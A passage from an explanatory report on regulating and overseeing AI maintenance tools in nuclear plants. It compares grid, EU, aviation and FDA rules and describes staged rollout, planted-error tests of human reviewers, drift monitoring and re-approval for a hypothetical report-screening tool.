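Operators had organised their work around the alarm program, even though it controlled no equipment and a vendor would have called it purely advisory. The fault moved much faster than most maintenance problems, and a nuclear plant would normally have days to notice that its screener had stopped. But the blackout still shows why a plant should test such a tool while it seems to be working. With the hypothetical screener, the plant could file an artificial report of a leaking emergency pump every morning and have separate software alert a named person if the report doesn't appear with a high priority within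 the hour. FirstEnergy's support staff restarted the server on the afternoon of the blackout without checking that the alarms had come back, so the plant should also run the test after every restart.

### North American grid rules

NERC's rules were voluntary in 2003, but Congress later made them mandatory once the federal energy regulator approves them. They specify results, let each company choose its technology, and have no separate requirements for AI.

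The cyber security standards apply mainly to computers whose failure or misuse would harm the grid within 15 minutes. They rate these systems as high, medium or low impact and set stricter requirements for higher ratings. An alarm program in a large control room clearly qualifies. A program that helps schedule next month's maintenance may not, even if its mistakes could eventually cause more damage.

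For systems rated high or medium, the CIP-010 standard requires the utility to keep a baseline, a record of approved software versions, open network ports and security patches. Any change to the baseline needs authorisation. This works for software on the utility's own machines. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* (2026) points out that a vendor can change how a tool behaves by updating its model, without changing anything in the baseline, so the utility's change process may never detect the update. Ampyx Cyber is a consultancy that sells help with such problems, but the gap follows from what the baseline contains.

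Utilities also keep poor records of what the tools do. An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) thought most utilities could not reconstruct what information an AI system had used, what it had done and why. Utilities already use AI to decide which maintenance to do first. If such a program postponed work on a transformer that later failed, investigators might have a harder task than NERC had in 2003, when the records existed but had been timestamped by clocks that were not synchronized. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that an audit of utilities' AI in New York cited their "growing dependency" on it as a risk.

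The most relevant guidance is still in preparation. In August 2026 EPRI, the research institute that also managed the NIVA pilot for nuclear plants, launched an initiative called SAFERai.power. T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities* lists three planned products:

- a framework of failure modes, autonomy levels, safeguards and tiers of use
- templates in which both the supplier and the utility document a system's risks
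- an open-source toolkit for assessing tools, with more scrutiny for riskier uses

The founding members include NERC, two large grid operators and several companies that run nuclear plants, among them Constellation, PG&E and Southern Company. Microsoft and NVIDIA, which sell AI products to the industry, are also members. CAISO is not on the published list. Nobody has to use the results. Their value will depend on whether the templates require error rates from real use or only a supplier's description.

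The grid's rules are much firmer after something goes wrong. Companies have to report major disturbances on standard forms, and they report cyber incidents to the industry's information-sharing centre and to CISA, according to *Technical Talk with RF* (2026) from ReliabilityFirst, which oversees compliance in part of the eastern United States. NERC also publishes lessons from individual failures. Of two recent ones, one concerns a control system that had trouble switching to its backup, and the other a loss of telecommunications after poor oversight of a contractor, according to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter July 2026* (2026).

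### The EU AI Act and safety components

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, applies its main requirements to "high-risk" systems. These include AI that its maker intends as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, in road traffic or in critical digital infrastructure. The Act's preamble gives monitoring water pressure as an example.

The maker, which the Act calls the provider, must manage risks throughout the system's life, justify its data, write technical documentation and build in automatic logging. It must also achieve suitable accuracy and security, and design the system so that people can oversee it. The article on oversight mentions automation bias. The organisation that uses the system must assign competent people to supervise it and keep its logs for at least six months. None of these articles sets a maximum miss rate. The Act leaves such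 details to technical standards and the provider.

An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Systems already in service when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. A water company that installs a pressure monitor in mid-2027 could therefore run it for years without meeting the duties, provided it does not change the design significantly. The exemption would continue even if staff came to depend on the monitor completely.

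Providers of most infrastructure tools assess their own compliance with the EU AI Act. The Act requires an outside body to assess some uses of AI, such as certain biometric systems, but not safety components in water or electricity supply. The Act mostly does not apply directly to rail and aviation equipment, because the EU regulates that equipment under separate laws that are supposed to take the Act's requirements into account later.

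It is hard to tell which maintenance tools count as safety components. The 2024 text defines a safety component partly by its purpose and partly by whether its failure would endanger people or property. The preamble is narrower and refers to systems that directly protect infrastructure or people. If the plant with the hypothetical screener were in the EU, the broad definition might include the screener, because closing a report of a leaking emergency pump could endanger people. The vendor would reply that the screener sorts text and doesn't directly protect anything. The vendor could also use an exemption for systems that only perform a preparatory task and pose no significant risk. It would decide for itself whether the exemption applied, but would have to document that decision. A court or regulator might disagree with the vendor, but probably only after an accident.

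The Act is stronger on changes of role, which few other infrastructure rules address so directly. A provider must repeat its assessment after a substantial modification. If a company gives a high-risk purpose to a system that was not high-risk, including general-purpose AI such as a language model, the company becomes the provider and takes on all the provider's duties. A utility that bought a chat assistant to search manuals, and later had it decide which pressure alarms to ignore, could not rely on the original vendor's paperwork.

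The Act also requires providers to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, or within two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. But someone first has to recognise that the AI contributed. After a pipe bursts, investigators may examine the pipe without checking whether software had ranked an earlier leak report too low.

### Aviation's levels of AI

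Guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) divides AI into three levels, each with two parts. The maintenance examples here are hypothetical.

| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps a person gather or analyse information | Software picks out photographs of damaged engine blades. |
| 1B | Helps a person choose what to do | It suggests replacing one blade, and an engineer decides. |
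| 2A | Carries out actions under a person's direction | The engineer chooses the repair, and the software books the parts and the hangar. |
| 2B | Decides and acts while a person supervises | It moves the date of the next inspection, and a planner watching can move it back. |
| 3A | Decides and acts alone, but alerts a person when it needs help | It schedules all inspections and calls the planner if readings conflict. |
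| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | It schedules all inspections and nobody reviews them. |

EASA's levels, unlike the NRC's, describe only who decides. EASA judges the consequence of a failure separately, and the evidence it expects depends on both. Its levels also distinguish giving information from giving advice, which the NRC's scale doesn't do for uses that affect safety. That distinction would have been useful for NIVA, which began by finding documents and is due to start suggesting the causes of faults.

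On this scale, version 1 of the screener, which suggests a category, is at level 1B. Version 2 sets priorities that people can reverse, which fits level 2B if someone is actually monitoring them. Version 3 closes reports that nobody has read, which would be level 3B. EASA's detailed 2024 guidance stops at level 2, so an applicant with a tool like version 3 would have no agreed way to show that it was safe.

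The guidance asks applicants to define the exact conditions in which the AI will work and to show that the training data covers them. It also assumes that learning ends before approval, so the model in service is the one the developer tested. Monthly retraining would therefore fall outside the guidance. Such retraining can teach an anomaly detector to treat wear as normal, though a fixed model may lose some accuracy as engines age. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on its first formal proposal on trustworthy AI. Until such rules are in force, the levels remain guidance, and much of the software in repair workshops is checked through the maintenance manual and by the person who signs for the work.

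### What nuclear plants could borrow

The table compares the rules that matter most for maintenance tools. The water row uses EU law, which doesn't apply to Yorkshire Water.

| | Prior approval | Independent testing | Incident reporting | Control of later changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Power grids, North America** | None for the AI itself | Not required; EPRI's toolkit will be voluntary | Mandatory for major disturbances and cyber incidents | Mandatory baseline for covered computers, which a vendor's model update may bypass |
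| **Freight railways, US** | Needed to reduce required visual inspections | The FRA reviews the railways' evidence | Mandatory for serious accidents | Conditions attached to the permission |
| **Aviation, Europe** | Needed for aircraft systems; approved instructions govern maintenance methods | The authority reviews the manufacturer's tests | Mandatory, normally within 72 hours, with protection for people who report | Authority approves major design changes; AI guidance assumes a fixed model |
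| **Water supply, EU** | The provider's own assessment, from December 2027, for safety components | Not required | Mandatory for serious incidents involving high-risk AI, from December 2027 | New assessment after a substantial modification or a new high-risk purpose |
| **Nuclear power, US** | Depends mostly on the plant's licence documents | Required for some safety-related uses | Mandatory for specified events | The plant screens most changes itself |

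The FRA's approach would probably be the most useful to nuclear regulators, who already control sensor calibration this way. They could do the same for condition reports by setting how many a person must read. Such a rule wouldn't need updating with each generation of AI. But it could preserve pointless work, since many reports are about trivial problems such as cracked sidewalks, so it would be better to apply it only to reports that could concern safety-related equipment.

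A plant could adopt the AI Act's rule on new purposes without waiting for a regulator, by stating in its procedures that whoever gives a tool a new use is responsible for the evidence. A planner who asks a document agent which precautions a job needs would then have to find out whether anyone has tested the agent for that. Plants could also adopt aviation's fixed model and its protection for people who report mistakes. A technician who accepted a wrong diagnosis from the software knows things that no log records, and is more likely to share them if doing so won't end her career. Nuclear plants already share event reports through INPO, so they would mainly need to add a question about whether AI had any part in the event.

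The grid's templates for suppliers and utilities could work in nuclear plants with little change, especially as some of the same companies will help to write them. The grid's 15-minute threshold would not work there, because it is aimed at sudden failures. Boric acid ate through the steel at Davis-Besse over years, so the threshold would have excluded any software that sorted reports about the corrosion.

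Water companies can evaluate a sewer tool in service because blockages are common, crews soon learn whether each prediction was right, and one miss usually does limited harm. Subway operators get similar feedback on track predictions. At nuclear plants, serious condition reports are much rarer, and staff may not discover that a tool ranked one wrongly until the equipment fails. Penalties after a failure are also a poor substitute for evidence beforehand when the failure could release radioactive material.

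Approvals in aviation depend on large numbers of nearly identical machines. A manufacturer can test an inspection tool on one type of engine and use the result for thousands of others. Two nuclear plants of the same design may differ in their valves, their procedures and the way their staff write after forty years of separate repairs. So even if a tool had general approval, each plant would have to do far more of the checking than an airline does.

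## Introducing the tool in stages and re-approving it when its role grows

A plant can check a new tool in five stages: a test on past data, shadow operation, use with every output checked, use with sampled checks, and wider use. In shadow operation, the tool runs on live data but its output does not affect the work. People rely on the tool a little more at each stage, so the plant should collect the evidence for each stage before starting it.

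### The five stages

Version 1 of the hypothetical screener only suggests a category, so it fits the stage at which people check every output. Version 2 sets priorities that take effect unless someone objects, so it fits the stage at which people check a sample. Version 3 also closes reports, so it fits the stage of wider use.

| Stage | Entry condition | What the plant measures | Who approves the next stage | What sends the tool back |
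|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Past data** | A task description, a hazard analysis and test reports the vendor has never had | Serious reports missed, false alarms, blank outputs | The programme's manager and the independent reviewer | A miss rate above the limit, or answers leaked into training |
| **Shadow operation** | Miss rate within the limit on past data | Disagreements with the committee, breakdowns, delays | The plant's safety review committee | More misses on live reports than on old ones |
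| **Every output checked** | Six months of shadow operation, trained reviewers, a tested manual route | Planted errors caught, overrides, review times | The site's senior manager, on the safety review committee's advice | Reviewers catch too few errors, or the tool misses too many |
| **Sampled checks** | A new safety case and a catch rate that has held for a year | Errors in the sample, objections, reports opened | The same, plus the regulator if the licence requires it | More serious reports left at minor priority than the safety case allows |
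| **Wider use** | A new safety case for each new task, unit or plant | The same, separately for each use | The same, again for each further extension | A failed limit in that use |

The manager who benefits from the saved labour should never be the only person to approve a move to the next stage. Returning the tool to an earlier stage should take only one signature, because staff who need a committee meeting to do it will tend to wait for more evidence.

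CISA and its partners advise operators to start on equipment built for testing, where rough tests allow quick corrections. Operators should then test on realistic systems outside live operation before moving to the live system. Old condition reports describe a plant's weaknesses, so copies used for testing need the same protection as the originals.

In six months of shadow operation, the hypothetical plant collects about 6,000 reports, 60 of them serious. The committee works as usual without seeing the tool's output. Suppose the committee and the tool disagree on 240 reports. Experts read all 240, plus a sample of those on which the committee and the tool agree, since both can be wrong. The six months should include a refuelling outage. If none is due, engineers can replay the reports from the last outage at the rate they originally arrived.

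Shadow operation can't show how people react to the tool's suggestions, because nobody sees them. The plant can learn this only once the committee starts working with the suggestions. At that stage, the software could still hide its suggestion on one report in ten until the committee has entered its own category. This would give the plant a continuing record of what its people decide unaided.

### Testing the reviewers with planted errors

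In a planted-error test, the plant deliberately gives reviewers wrong suggestions and counts how many they correct. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of ordinary bags.

The hypothetical plant takes 50 serious reports from earlier years, changes the dates and equipment numbers, sets the screener's suggestion to "minor", and mixes them into the quarter's 3,000 real reports. Someone outside the committee keeps a list of the planted reports and removes each one once the committee has decided on it, so that no mechanic is sent to look for a leak that doesn't exist. She also keeps them out of the fault counts and the retraining data.

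Suppose the plant runs the test while the committee is checking every output, and again a year later:

| | First test | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | 45 of 50 (90%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| 95% interval for the catch rate | 78 to 97% | 45 to 74% |
| Serious reports the tool ranks too low | 4% | 2% |
| Serious reports that get past both, per year | About 0.5 | About 1 |

The interval is the range of true catch rates that fit the result reasonably well. If the reviewers were as good as before, a difference this large would arise by chance about once in a thousand pairs of tests.

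The vendor would point out that the screener now makes half as many mistakes, and ask to move to sampled checks. But reviewers now miss a larger share of those mistakes. A year earlier, the screener would be expected to get 4.8 serious reports wrong and reviewers to miss 10% of these, letting about 0.5 through. Now it would be expected to get 2% of the year's 120 serious reports wrong, or 2.4, and reviewers to miss 40% of these, letting about 1 through. Given the uncertainty in the catch rates, the earlier figure could be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.0 and the later one from 0.6 to 1.3, so the plant can't be sure that the overall result is worse.

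It should stop the expansion anyway. The screener's 2% comes from kinds of fault the plant already knows about, but the reviewers are also there to catch kinds it doesn't know about. If a new type of valve leaks in a way that the screener always misreads, reviewers who would have let through one in ten of those reports will now let through four in ten. Sampled checks would reduce this protection further.

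A limit set in advance makes the decision easier to defend. If the plant had required reviewers to catch at least 75% of planted errors, the entire first interval would be above the limit and the entire later one below it. The safety case for version 2 requires staff to catch only 40%, so 60% is still enough. But the safety case also depends on the rate holding steady, and another fall of the same size would reduce it to 30%.

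When the plant stops the expansion, the committee can keep using version 1 while the plant finds out why the rate fell. Somebody may have shortened the meeting, or a new screen layout may be hiding the original text. After finding the cause, the plant repeats the test.

Like the trial in version 2's safety case, the test probably overstates how well reviewers perform, because planted errors far outnumber real ones. A harder second set could also cause a drop, so the plant should draw both sets at random from the same pool. Errors that one committee judges together aren't fully independent, so the true intervals are somewhat wider. Staff should know that tests take place, but not when, and the results shouldn't count against individuals.

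### Signs that a tool has gained authority

Between tests, the plant can watch for signs, which take less effort to track, that people are checking the tool's output less or that the output is being used more widely. Each sign can have a harmless explanation.

| Sign | How to measure it | Harmless explanation | How to tell the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer overrides | Share of suggestions that reviewers change | The tool has improved | Compare with the reports on which the suggestion was hidden |
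| Shorter reviews | Time spent on each report, and share of reports opened | A clearer screen | Bring the next planted-error test forward |
| Staff can't do the task by hand | Speed and accuracy on days without the tool | An unusually hard day | Give the same reports to experienced screeners |
| New data connections | Comparison of the tool's accounts and links with the approved list | Engineers replaced a server | Ask who requested the link and why |
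| Other systems use the output | Record of which people and programs read it | A backup copy | Trace the output to the decisions it affects |

Suppose reviewers used to change 5% of the tool's suggestions and now change 1%. On reports where the suggestion is hidden, the committee still disagrees with the tool 4% of the time. Reviewers who see the suggestions are therefore accepting about three in four of those they would have rejected on their own. They may have good reasons for accepting some of them, but the tool has clearly gained influence.

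New connections and uses are easier to detect if the plant keeps good records. CISA and its partners recommend an inventory of AI components and of everything that relies on them. They also advise operators to give the AI its own identity in the logs, separate from any person or ordinary program. If the plant logs every accepted suggestion under "screening committee", an engineer reading the records two years later can't tell which decisions began with the software.

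### Drift

A tool can become less accurate without anyone changing it. The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC distinguish between data drift, in which the data stop resembling the tool's training data, and model drift, in which the relationship the model learned no longer holds. If a new contractor writes "weeping" where plant staff wrote "dripping", the data have drifted. If the plant switches to a packing material that fails soon after it starts to drip, the model has drifted, because the same words now describe a more urgent fault.

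The plant can often detect data drift without knowing the right answers. The screener normally ranks 60% of reports as minor. With 1,000 reports a month, chance alone would typically move that share by about 1.5 percentage points, so a month at 66% deserves an investigation. Reports tend to arrive in clusters, so the plant should base its alarm limit on how much the share varied in past months.

Model drift is harder to detect, because someone has to work out the right answers. Suppose the screener's miss rate rises from 2% to 10%, so that it ranks 12 serious reports a year as minor. Experts who read a random tenth of the reports ranked as minor would find about one of the 12. They would find more by focusing on reports that name safety-related equipment, and on faults that later turned out to be worse than the report suggested.

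Rerunning a fixed set of old reports detects changes in the software but not in the plant, because the old reports stay the same when the plant changes. The plant therefore needs to add recent reports to the set every quarter.

### Updates and version control

A screener's version includes the model, any written instructions given to a language model, the score thresholds, the fixed rules and the documents the tool can search. The plant should record all of these under one version number and attach that number to every output. If an update proves faulty after three weeks, staff can then find the about 720 reports it ranked and screen them again.

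The plant should run its own tests on a supplier's update before anyone uses it. Besides comparing total scores, engineers should look at each report whose category changed, because an update can replace scattered misses with several of one kind without changing the score.

The plant should keep the previous version installed so that it can switch back. This may not be possible if the supplier hosts the model and retires old versions, and the plant would then have to return to manual screening or accept a model it hasn't finished testing. The plant should settle this in the contract. When a security fix can't wait for a full test, the plant can install it at once and have people check every output until the tests are complete.

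### Practice without the tool

If the committee screens reports by hand one day a month to keep the manual route usable, the plant gives up about a twentieth of the time the tool saves. Planting a few serious reports on those days will show whether the committee is accurate as well as fast.

New members need more practice than this because they have never done the job unaided. The plant could have them rank a few hundred old reports and discuss their mistakes with someone experienced in screening before they see any of the tool's suggestions. The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC recommend considering a minimum qualification for people whose jobs AI supplements. Without one, a plant may gradually staff its committee with people who can operate the tool but can't assess a leak themselves.

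For sensor monitoring, CISA and its partners suggest teaching staff to check the software against other evidence, such as voltage readings, a separate vibration sensor or their own senses. A mechanic who knows how a healthy bearing sounds and feels has some basis for doubting the software's diagnosis.

### Reporting mistakes and withdrawing the tool

A near miss is an error that somebody caught late or by luck, such as a wrongly ranked report that an engineer happened to open while looking for something else. Plant workers can already record near misses by writing condition reports about the tool. Those reports should go straight to a person, because otherwise the screener would rank reports of its own errors.

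A useful report on such an error includes the tool's version, its inputs and outputs, what the reviewer could see, and how someone discovered the error. Other plants that use the same model need this information too.

A screener that misses 2% of serious reports should miss two or three a year at this plant. If nobody reports any misses, people are probably not noticing them or not writing them down. A rise in reported misses may only mean that staff have become more willing to report them.

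Withdrawal can mean going back one stage, switching the tool off for a time or removing it. The shift manager should be able to suspend the tool immediately, on suspicion alone, but restarting it should require the same approval as its current stage did. The plant also needs to tell everyone who uses the tool's output about any withdrawal, including the owners of other programs that read that output.

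Withdrawing the tool doesn't undo its past decisions. If the plant withdraws version 3 after six months because of a fault, the tool will have closed about 3,600 reports. Rereading them at two minutes each would take one person three working weeks. If the plant can't spare anyone for that, it isn't ready to let the tool close reports.

### Changes that need a new safety assessment

The plant should assess the tool again when any of these changes:

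- what the tool decides, or what happens if nobody acts on its output
- the data it reads
- the people, units or plants that use it
- the decisions and programs that depend on its output
- the amount of human checking, even if the software is the same
- a fixed rule or other safeguard that the safety case relies on
- the model or its settings, beyond limits agreed in advance
- the plant's equipment or reporting habits, if old tests have become a poor guide

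The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, uses similar triggers for software. A 2019 FDA discussion paper lists changes that introduce a new risk of significant harm, alter the controls against such harm or significantly affect what the device does clinically.

Moving the screener from suggesting categories to closing reports meets several of the plant's conditions for re-approval, because it changes what the tool decides, what happens if nobody acts and how much people check.

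Some of the old evidence still applies to version 3. The nightly check that the installed model is the tested one works as before. The planted-error results don't carry over, because no one reviews the reports that version 3 closes. The measured miss rate carries over only in part, because it covers all the reports that the tool ranked as minor, and version 3 closes only those with the highest scores.

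The new evidence takes time to collect. Suppose the tool closes 6,000 reports a year, none of them on safety-related equipment because a fixed rule keeps those open, and the plant will accept at most three serious reports among the 6,000, or one in 2,000. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than this, experts would have to read about 6,000 reports that the tool would have closed, a year's worth, without finding a serious one. If they found one, they would need about 9,500, or 19 months' worth. The plant can collect these safely by returning the new function to shadow operation, where the tool marks the reports it would close but people still handle them all.

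### What the checking costs

Suppose version 1 saves five committee members one minute each on every report, or 1,000 hours a year in total. If two experts each spend five minutes per report checking a monthly sample of 50, that takes 100 hours a year. Preparing 200 planted errors a year at 15 minutes each takes another 50 hours, and working one day a month without the tool gives up about 50 more. Together these checks use a fifth of the time saved, before the plant tests an update or writes a new safety case. These figures are invented, but a plant can make the same estimate before it buys the tool. If the checking would take more time than the tool saves, the plant should do without the tool rather than skip the checking.

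Plants also find it hard to hire the people this work needs. Al Rashdan and colleagues list a shortage of data analysts and uneven acceptance by staff among the obstacles to new monitoring tools at the utility they studied. A company with several plants can share the analysts and much of the testing among them, while the owner of a single plant has to pay for all of it.

Updating a safety case is expensive partly because people redo more of it than they need to. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite a survey that found the work mostly manual, costly and prone to error, and found that people overestimate how much each change affects. They propose labelling every claim with the effort required to renew its evidence. After a change, engineers would sort the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and redo only the last two groups, starting with the claims that matter most for safety. Their demonstration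 covered only the design of an imagined robot, so the saving is unproven.

### Changes agreed in advance

Repeated approval can make a plant less safe. Suppose an update would cut the screener's miss rate from 4% to 2%, and approval takes six months. During the wait, the old version misranks about one more serious report than the new one would have. People may also stop proposing small improvements, or save them up for one large update, which is harder to test.

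The nuclear industry has made this objection about test intervals. *NRC Grants Plants Flexibility in Maintenance Checks*, from the trade association NEI, describes how the NRC reversed a violation it had issued over how plants change these intervals. If the violation had stood, 270 changes would have needed further review, which NEI thought would have added paperwork with little benefit to safety. NEI represents the companies that would have done the paperwork, but the NRC came to agree.

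The best answer is to approve some changes in advance, along with the tests they must pass. The FDA permits this for medical devices that use AI. Its guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025), describes a plan with three parts. The manufacturer lists the specific changes it intends to make. It explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result against set criteria and release the update. It also assesses the benefits and risks of the changes. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

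One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The plan lets the manufacturer retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as it still detects nearly as many real emergencies. A retrained version that passes can go straight into use. If the manufacturer finds that the new model can also predict instability before it begins, and wants to advertise this, it has to apply again because the plan contains no tests for prediction. This applies even though the model is as accurate as before at its original task.

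The manufacturer also has to follow the agreed method. In another example, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as its plan allows, but judges the results against a different standard from the one it promised. The company also needs a new application.

In the patient-monitor example, the manufacturer also guards against gradual decline by comparing each new version with the original device. If a plant compared each version of a screener only with the last one and allowed a loss of one percentage point each time, four updates could reduce the share of serious reports the screener catches from 96% to 92%. *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* (FDA, Health Canada and MHRA, 2023), from the American, Canadian and British regulators, calls for attention to cumulative changes as well as individual ones. It also calls for a way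 to stop or reverse a change that fails its criteria.

US nuclear plants already work this way with test intervals. Limerick received permission in 2006 to change how often it tests equipment without asking the NRC each time, and the NRC made the arrangement generally available (Federal Register, 2009). A plant moves most of its time-based test intervals from the licence into its own programme and changes them using an NRC-approved method. Under that method, described in a document from the NRC's archive, a panel approves or adjusts each new interval. The plant then monitors the results, reassesses them periodically and readjusts the interval if necessary. According to the Technical Specifications Task Force (TSTF), an industry group, the plant still needs the NRC's prior approval if a new interval would require a different limit in the technical specifications.

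Even with advance agreement, changes take a lot of work. Another document in the NRC's archive describes evaluating a single interval as resource-intensive. The Callaway plant in Missouri got its permission in 2011 and had extended only two intervals by the end of 2017.

A plan agreed in advance could cover retraining the screener each year on new reports, making its threshold more cautious and adding support for a new report form. Each new version would have to catch at least as many serious reports as the original, both overall and for each main type of fault. The plan would not cover letting the screener close reports or read sensor data, or reducing the committee's checks.

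Re-approval should also include a test of the people who check the tool's work, since they may check less once it makes fewer mistakes. The plant could install the improved version straight away, repeat the planted-error test three months later, and return to the old version or restore fuller checks if the catch rate has fallen below the limit.
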